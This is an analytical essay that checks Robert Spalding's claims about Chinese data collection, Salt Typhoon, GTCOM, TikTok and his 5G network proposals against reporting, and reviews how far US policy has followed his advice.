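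Chinese equipment played no known part in the hacking campaign. Senator Tom Cotton had told the British MPs in 2020 that Huawei made up "a trivial fraction of a percent" of American networks. Lin testified to Congress's US-China commission in 2026 that the hackers used ordinary weaknesses in network devices and old administrative systems. In August 2025, American and allied agencies published technical advice on the campaign that listed known flaws in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks.

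Jones was right that China could spy on phone networks without Huawei, but wrong to expect that operators would notice, since the Salt Typhoon hackers stayed inside some networks for many months. Equipment is still a concern because a supplier with legitimate access would be even harder to spot. Salt Typhoon also supports Spalding's more basic point that Beijing badly wants the data that phone networks carry.

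### GTCOM

GTCOM, the translation company whose data would be hard to train a model on, is Spalding's most specific example of a Chinese firm collecting data for the state. In Ottawa, he relied on *Engineering Global Consent*, a 2019 report by Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Readers can check what he said against Hoffman's own summary of the report, *Engineering consent*, published by Open Forum.

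| Spalding in 2020 | Hoffman and others |
|---|---|
| The finance ministry and the Party's propaganda arm own GTCOM | A state-owned enterprise owns it, and the Party's Central Propaganda Department directly supervises that enterprise |
| It collects 2 to 3 petabytes a year | The company claims this for just one of its many platforms |
| Its technology is built into Huawei products | Huawei is a "strategic partner" |
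| Its data goes to the intelligence arm of the Chinese military | It supplies propaganda and intelligence tools to the party-state |

GTCOM's parent company is China Publishing Group, according to the South China Morning Post. Spalding was therefore right that GTCOM belongs to the state and answers to propaganda officials, though it is more accurate to say they supervise the company than own it. If anything, he understated the volume of data. The company's figures don't quite agree, since it also claims 10 terabytes a day, or about 3.7 petabytes a year.

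Spalding overreached by presenting the transfer of data to the Chinese military as a known fact. Hoffman calls GTCOM "a company openly contributing to state security and intelligence data collection", and the newspaper reported that her study warned of support for military intelligence. That makes it quite likely, but not certain, that the armed forces get some of the data.

The platform behind the 2 to 3 petabytes gathers traditional and social media, much of which anyone can read. The private data is more worrying. Hoffman writes that GTCOM keeps whatever its customers translate, and China Info Blocks' *About the project*, which describes later research built on her report, adds that the company claims access to data from software and connected devices it supplies. Most of its translation customers are other Chinese technology companies. If a foreign business translates a confidential contract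 with such a tool, a firm that works for the propaganda department may get it without hacking.

### Cloud services

A cloud provider rents out computers and storage, so it may hold a customer's files, emails and entire databases. Because it controls the machines, the provider can usually read this data unless the customer encrypts it and keeps the key.

In the 2025 interview, Spalding worried about the destruction of American clouds. A former bomber pilot, he said he would need to hit only "a couple of Amazon sites" and a few belonging to the phone companies to bring down communications and computing across the country. This is surely too few, but he has a point about how concentrated the infrastructure is. His argument is also a sales pitch, since his company, SEMPRE, makes equipment that puts small, hardened pieces of the cloud at individual mobile-phone sites.

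The most serious official accusation against a Chinese provider is that Alibaba gave the Chinese government and military access to customer data, including IP addresses and payment records. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that a White House memo made this allegation. Alibaba called it false, and the newspaper could not verify it independently. The allegation is plausible given Chinese law, but it is unproven.

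The known thefts again involve other companies' systems. The British MPs heard about APT10, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, which broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and so gained control over those firms' networks. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

An American provider can also put data within reach of Chinese law. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The Americans who supervised these engineers often lacked the skill to judge their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days of the report. Nobody has shown that any data leaked, but checking where the provider had its headquarters would not have revealed the problem.

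### From records to people

The most obvious use for this data is to find, follow and recruit particular people. One set of records may reveal little, but an agency can combine several. A clearance file identifies an intelligence officer, a hotel booking shows where she travelled, and call records show whom she called while there. Lin adds that signs of illness or financial stress can help an agency choose whom to approach or blackmail.

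China can also buy data, which a ban on Chinese apps would not prevent. Researchers at Duke University found in 2023 that American data brokers would sell personal details of serving military personnel for as little as 12 cents a record. Some hackers also steal data in the hope of finding a buyer. In 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, with breaking into computers both on government orders and on their own initiative, then selling what they found to Chinese state agencies.

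Lin also warns that shipping, fuel and telecoms records would help Chinese war planners work out where a small disruption would most delay American forces on their way to Taiwan. This is a reasonable inference from Chinese military writing, and American intelligence agencies have said publicly that Beijing might attack such systems in a crisis.

### Can Beijing change minds without anyone noticing?

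Spalding's claims about influence are harder to test, partly because he doesn't expect direct evidence. The YouTuber and the psychological research he cited about TikTok provide little evidence. He relies mainly on his method of comparing the Party's interests with events.

Spalding's reasoning works well in one of his examples. He told Jekielek that Washington had let Nvidia sell AI chips to China again because Beijing was withholding rare-earth magnets, which American weapons need. Asked if he knew this, he said "not as a fact", but the magnets had started to flow once the two sides met. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the link in July 2025, when he said the chips were part of the deal on magnets. Here Beijing had announced its export controls, the timing was close, and few other explanations fitted.

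A much worse example is Spalding's use of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who said "screw your freedom" during the pandemic, to illustrate how Americans slowly come to think as the Party would like. Schwarzenegger was telling people to wear masks, and even someone who finds the remark obnoxious doesn't need Chinese influence to explain it.

The two cases differ in how likely the event would have been without the Party. Magnets probably wouldn't have started moving just then for some unrelated reason. But Americans have argued about freedom and distrusted each other since long before TikTok, so further arguments are almost no evidence about whether Beijing is stirring them up.

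Mueller and Farhat argue that influence through TikTok would defeat itself, because users would leave an app that fed them speeches by Xi Jinping. This is a good answer to worries about crude propaganda, but it doesn't address the subtler influence Spalding has in mind well. An app could, for example, show people less about Tibet. Researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute, which works with Rutgers University, reported in 2023 that hashtags on subjects Beijing dislikes were much rarer on TikTok than on Instagram. Critics replied that Instagram is older and has different users, which could explain at least some of the gap.

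Even if Beijing did manipulate TikTok's feed, it might not change many minds. Mueller and Farhat also argue that recommendation algorithms are good at predicting what people will like but can't change it, so they can only amplify existing tendencies. And TikTok competes with thousands of other sources of news and opinion in the United States.

Amplifying existing tendencies might be enough, however. Spalding told Jekielek that Beijing wants Democrats and Republicans to hate each other even more, which would not require anyone to change sides. A video feed can also show people some subjects and omit others. But Spalding offers no measurement of any shift in opinion, so his claim that attitudes are changing slowly and unnoticed may be true but is untested.

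### The march and the inherited score

The march to Trump Tower on 12 November 2016 did take place, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, advertised it through a Facebook page called BlackMattersUS. Spalding gave the page's name as Black Lives Matter, which is a real American movement.

Press reports put the march at 5,000 to 10,000 people, so Spalding's lower figure of 10,000 is at the top of their range. His higher figure, 15,000 to 25,000, may come from Facebook, where about 16,000 people said they planned to attend. New Yorkers had also been protesting against Trump since the day after the election, so many of the marchers would probably have protested anyway. The march took little more than employees with fake accounts and a Facebook event page, though Spalding credits it to AI bots and big-data analysis. The employees' company also promoted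 a pro-Trump rally in New York on the same day.

Spalding's claim that Chinese children inherit their parents' social credit score is less accurate, since there is no national score. He probably had in mind a blacklist that Chinese courts keep of people who fail to obey judgments against them, mostly over debts. People on it can't buy plane tickets or pay for their children to attend expensive private schools. The blacklist is probably also the source of Rogers's statement to the MPs that China had barred 6 million people from planes and trains, though he said the Party had deemed them unworthy.

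In 2025 Spalding was still describing a score that falls when someone jaywalks or misses the rent, until they can't get a job, a home or a bank account. Some cities have tried point systems, and the courts' blacklist can hurt critics as well as debtors. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, was put on it after losing a defamation case and couldn't buy a plane ticket. The authorities needed a court judgment and his identity number to block him, but no data from his phone.

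## What does Spalding want done, and how much of it has happened?

Spalding first wanted the United States to build a new, secure mobile network. He later added that people should own the data they create, and by 2024 he wanted to separate Western institutions completely from the Chinese Communist Party. The United States has not built such a network or adopted his idea of data ownership. It has done much more to exclude Chinese equipment and apps, but there is little sign that it did so because of him.

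### The Secure 5G memo

Axios revealed the network plan on 28 January 2018 in *Scoop*, a news story based on a leaked memo and slides. In the memo, the National Security Council's *Secure 5G* (2018), Spalding compared the network to Eisenhower's interstate highways and proposed finishing it in three years.

Spalding described two ways to build the network. The government could build and run a single network and lease capacity to AT&T, Verizon and the other carriers, or each carrier could build its own. A person familiar with the drafting told Axios that the second was "really no option at all" and that the White House would actually be choosing between a government network and one built by a consortium of carriers.

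Spalding preferred a single network partly for technical reasons. He wanted to use radio frequencies between 3.7 and 4.2 gigahertz, whose signals travel far enough that carriers could reuse their 4G towers and add only about 20% more. He wrote that a carrier with a fifth of that band could offer a phone about 400 megabits a second, while a single network with all of it could offer several gigabits. This comparison overstates the benefit, because all the carriers' customers would share the single network.

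His other reasons concerned China. He wrote that Beijing reserved up to 70% of its mobile equipment market for Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE, and had given Huawei an estimated $100 billion in credit to finance sales abroad. He argued that a secure American network whose supply chain excluded both companies would give allies an alternative, and that without the network America would fall permanently behind China in the "information domain", including AI. Axios found it unclear what AI had to do with a mobile network. A secure network might keep some data from China, but it wouldn't by itself give American developers better data or more chips.

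Almost everyone whose support Spalding needed opposed his plan for a nationalised 5G network. Roll Call's *FCC's Pai, Industry Criticize Prospect of Federal Control of 5G* (2018) quotes Ajit Pai, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), calling it a "costly and counterproductive distraction". The carriers' trade group wanted to keep the free-market policies that it credited for America's lead in 4G. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who shared the worry about Chinese equipment, thought the network would be "expensive and duplicative". Mignon Clyburn, a Democrat on the FCC, also doubted that a federal network was the best approach (*Commissioner Clyburn Statement on 5G Deployment*, 2018).

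Some critics doubted that the network would be secure. In *Here's What You Need To Know About That 'Nationalized 5G' Proposal* (Meyer, 2018), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said it would presumably have to connect to the ordinary internet, so it would protect people no better than the internet already did. He thought a completely separate network might be safer, but couldn't see what use it would be. This problem would remain no matter who built the network.

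Spalding predicted that if carriers built separate networks, the government would probably need more than five years to free the frequencies, and some areas might wait seven to ten. The FCC auctioned 280 of the 500 megahertz for $81 billion, and carriers began using them in January 2022, four years after the memo. The usual process was faster than he expected, but it did not produce the secure network he wanted. By 2024, Chinese hackers were inside several of the same carriers' systems.

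Spalding left the White House on 31 January 2018, three days after the leak. Axios, summarising a *Washington Post* report, said that his temporary posting had not been renewed and that he had known this before the memo came out. Officials did not implicate him in the leak but said his advocacy had gone "beyond his role". TV Technology's *Author of 5G Memo That Never Was Departs White House*, however, quotes the *Post* as saying it was unclear whether he had leaked the memo, which he had shared widely.

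Spalding told Jekielek in 2025 that the telecoms industry had wanted him out because he was calling for hardened networks without Huawei. That could be true only if the industry had complained before the leak. It may have, since he had been showing people the plan.

### The second memo

A year later Spalding tried again, this time as a private citizen. *‘Mayhem and Mass Surveillance’ Ahead if China Dominates 5G Networks* (2019), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, describes a memo he sent to national security professionals that January. He warned that China could "weaponize cities" by taking over self-driving cars and drones. He again proposed a three-year project, which would build an encrypted network that isolates infected devices. He also wanted other democracies to push out Huawei and ZTE.

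This time he said that a company with enough airwaves could build the network. He also told Bloomberg that his first plan had not called for the government to build it. That is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft, where he described the United States building and running a single network and judged a government-secured network the best choice. But he had expected private capital to pay for the network, and Axios's source said a newer draft was neutral about who should build and own it.

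### What he means by data sovereignty

Spalding wanted an encrypted network with no back doors, so that the technology itself would protect people's property and data. He has never thought that banning Chinese equipment would be enough. In *To Prevent Lethal 5G, We Need a Digital Second Amendment* (Hudson Institute, early 2019), he wrote that a plan merely to wage war on Chinese manufacturers would have been "foolhardy".

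He gave more detail to British MPs in June 2020 (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). Today, a company that collects data can usually read it, copy it and combine it with other data. Spalding calls this an "open data model" and wants a closed one, in which the data stays encrypted and belongs to "the individual creator". He thinks the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, fails because it gives people legal rights while leaving the open model in place.

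Spalding proposes a form of data sovereignty in which individuals control their data through encryption, whereas in the Chinese version he describes, the state controls data through the Party's power over companies. In both, that control continues when the data crosses a border.

Spalding's version has serious gaps. He told the MPs that AI systems could still use the encrypted data, but didn't say how. One way is for a phone to train a model on its own data and send back only the changes to the model, though those changes can reveal something about the data. Some forms of encryption also let a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it, but far more slowly than on unencrypted data.

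It is also often unclear who created the data. When two people talk on the phone, the carrier creates the record of the call. In Spalding's example of a city camera that recognises you as you leave a building, the camera's owner could claim to have created the footage. A rule that the creator owns the data might therefore give you no control in the situation that worries him most.

His network would also require people to trust the government. In the first memo he wrote that the network must identify attackers and respond to them, and that the first step was "to take away anonymity". Woodward pointed out that owning the main mobile network would make surveillance much easier for a government. Spalding later insisted on encryption without back doors, which would protect what people say, but a network that identifies every user would still record whom they talk to.

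Later events have supported Spalding's call for encryption more than any other part of his plan. After the Salt Typhoon break-ins, American officials advised likely targets to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which stops the phone company from reading the messages. These apps give people some of the protection he wanted without requiring a new network.

### Radios, allies and complete separation

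Spalding also gave the MPs a plan for getting a secure network built. He said Western 5G radios were expensive because carriers ordered ten at a time, when the industry needed orders in the thousands. He wanted the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to buy the radios together in bulk. He later suggested adding NATO and Japan, whose military bases needed secure networks too. He also wanted the allies to pool their development money to build networks in poorer countries, which he compared to the Marshall Plan.

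Spalding wanted to build the new network alongside the old ones, because replacing Huawei equipment piece by piece would leave the old weaknesses in place. Rogers, who testified beside him, was more interested in a common security standard and in getting the government "out of the way" by auctioning airwaves. American policy since then has been closer to Rogers's advice.

By April 2024 Spalding's aim was much broader. He told the House Oversight Committee that "we must completely separate the institutions of the free world" from the Chinese Communist Party's influence. He did not specify in his written testimony what this separation would require. It could range from disclosing Chinese donations to ending trade and sending Chinese students home.

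### His company

Spalding has a direct financial interest in some of these proposals. His company, SEMPRE, sells hardened networks, and in the 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post he called the Defense Department "one of our big customers". He told Microwave Journal that SEMPRE's towers combine 5G radios with computers, encrypt the data and can survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Updating the software requires more than one person, a precaution he took from the handling of nuclear weapons. This rule would also make it harder for a supplier to slip harmful code into an update, which is the main worry about Huawei.

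The known contracts are fairly small. Air Force Global Strike Command announced a two-year, $1.8 million deal in *Partnership with technology company achieves communication node effectiveness ahead of schedule*. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists another from March 2026, worth up to $48.7 million, for anti-drone equipment and a base network at Whiteman Air Force Base, where Spalding used to fly the B-2. The database marks that contract as complete, with $45.3 million unused.

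He held these views before he had anything to sell, since he wrote the first memo while still in the Air Force. He also told Jekielek, "I don't care if it's us or somebody else", as long as someone protects the country. But he said in the same interview that he had been working on SEMPRE for six years, or since about 2019. By that account, he was already working on it when he urged the British MPs to support bulk purchases of military-grade 5G. The chairman introduced him only as a former official and a fellow of the Hudson Institute. His commercial interest is a good reason to want a second opinion on how much hardened equipment a country needs, though it doesn't make his advice wrong.

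The company has also changed how he talks about government. In 2019 he wrote that government, not industry, should be the starting point, but in 2025 he called SEMPRE the American approach because "it's not the government doing it".

### Huawei and ZTE

The Trump administration rejected the national network. *Raising the Bar to Protect Federal Government and Private-Sector Data*, which the White House published in 2019, says protection "will not come through network nationalization". It cites instead an order President Trump signed that May allowing the Commerce Department to review risky foreign technology. Congress then passed a law requiring a national 5G security strategy, which the government has pursued with industry.

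The US government has largely adopted Spalding's advice to exclude Huawei and ZTE. Congress barred federal agencies from buying their equipment in 2018, and in 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment from either company for sale. Congress also set up a "rip and replace" fund in 2020 to help smaller carriers remove the equipment they already had. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC put the cost at $4.98 billion, and Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

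Spalding supported the exclusion but did not start it. Rogers's committee in Congress had warned American companies against Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and 18 members of the intelligence committees wrote to the FCC about Huawei a month before Spalding's memo leaked. Spalding may have had more influence on a sentence in the 2017 National Security Strategy that promised a secure national 5G network. By his own account in The Spectator, he was invited to help lay out the strategy's policies on China and 5G.

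In July 2020, six weeks after Spalding testified in Britain, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It cited new American sanctions on Huawei's chips. The allies have not made the bulk purchase he proposed. Congress instead created a $1.5 billion fund in 2022, mainly to develop open radio equipment, which lets carriers mix parts from different suppliers.

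### TikTok and the trade in data

A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app removed from American app stores. The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, relying only on the data concern. The justices accepted that the government could act before China misused the data. They also accepted that it could single out TikTok although other companies collect similar data, because Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

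The Court therefore endorsed something close to Spalding's argument of 2019, but left aside his later worry about TikTok's influence.

President Trump postponed enforcement of the law for a year, until a joint venture took over TikTok's American app in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, took 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake at which the law would still have treated the app as foreign-controlled. Oracle looks after American users' data, but ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which agreed to retrain it on American data. The deal probably limits data collection more than it prevents influence.

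The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, comes closer to addressing Spalding's general concern. It forbids Americans to sell certain data to China and five other countries, or to companies and people tied to them. The amount of data that triggers the ban depends on how sensitive the data is. The ban applies above 100 people for genomes, 1,000 devices for precise locations, and 10,000 people for health or financial records. Some data about government employees and sites is covered in any amount. The rule applies even to encrypted data, so it relies less on encryption than Spalding does.

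The ban on sales doesn't apply to data a Chinese company collects directly from its own users, so it doesn't stop Temu from recording what its customers buy. It also doesn't give Americans ownership of their data, and an American broker may still build a file on you and sell it to another American company.

### Cars and chips

One of the dangers in Spalding's second memo is that China might turn cars into weapons. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule addresses this by banning Chinese software in internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

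The US government's main measures against Chinese AI are controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022. Chips hardly figured in Spalding's early proposals. Chinese developers have got round the controls partly by renting chips in other countries, and the controls do nothing about data. But Chinese language-model developers are much shorter of chips than of text, so the controls will probably hold them back more than anything Spalding proposed.

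### Are bans and separation worth the cost?

Pai and the carriers argued that a government network would drive out private investment. Spalding told the MPs that private investment would not build what the country needed. Consumers had paid for the 4G boom by buying smartphones, but industrial 5G depended on businesses that had not yet worked out how to profit from it. The $81 billion auction shows that carriers would invest in ordinary 5G, but not that they would pay to keep phones working after a hurricane or a nuclear attack. Spalding has a good case for spending public money on that protection, but the government could buy it without owning the whole network.

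A second objection is that bans on Chinese companies leave American ones free to collect the same data, which hackers can then steal. Spalding largely agrees, given what he says about Silicon Valley. His closed data model would restrict both, which makes it better in that respect than the policy Washington has chosen. The United States still has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Treating Chinese companies more strictly is justified because American companies do not answer to Beijing, so their data is at least harder for Beijing to get, but this does not justify ignoring what other companies collect.

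Complete separation would be far more expensive. The two countries still traded roughly $400 billion of goods in 2025. Separation would also hurt American AI, which relies heavily on Chinese researchers. MacroPolo found that about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States.

China would also retaliate, and has already begun to restrict American technology. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, Harrell (2025) lists a reported 2022 order for state companies in critical sectors to replace foreign software by the end of 2027, limits on the American chipmaker Micron, and plans to remove Intel and AMD chips from government computers. He adds that some Europeans also want to depend less on American technology, and American restrictions may make their position harder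 to argue against.

Spalding replies that dependence on China gives Beijing the means to retaliate. The dispute over rare-earth magnets supports him, but a country can remove that dependence by building magnet factories. In the 2025 interview, Spalding himself recommended using tariffs, industrial policy and the Defense Production Act for this purpose, which is a much more practical plan than complete separation.

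Harrell offers a better way to choose what to restrict. He separates four risks: spying, influence, cyberattacks on important networks, and physical attacks using connected devices such as cars. Encryption and third-party storage could reduce many of the risks to data. They help much less when a Chinese company keeps control of the software, because any update could carry malicious code. By this reasoning, a shopping app might need limits on what data it collects and where it stores the data, while a mobile network or a fleet of self-driving cars might justify a ban.

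Harrell also notes that a public list of major hacks since 2006 appears to include none in which Beijing clearly relied on a big international Chinese technology company. He suggests Beijing may be holding back until such companies' products are too deeply embedded to remove. If so, the case for a ban is stronger for equipment that takes years to replace, as Huawei's has, than for an app that people can delete in seconds.
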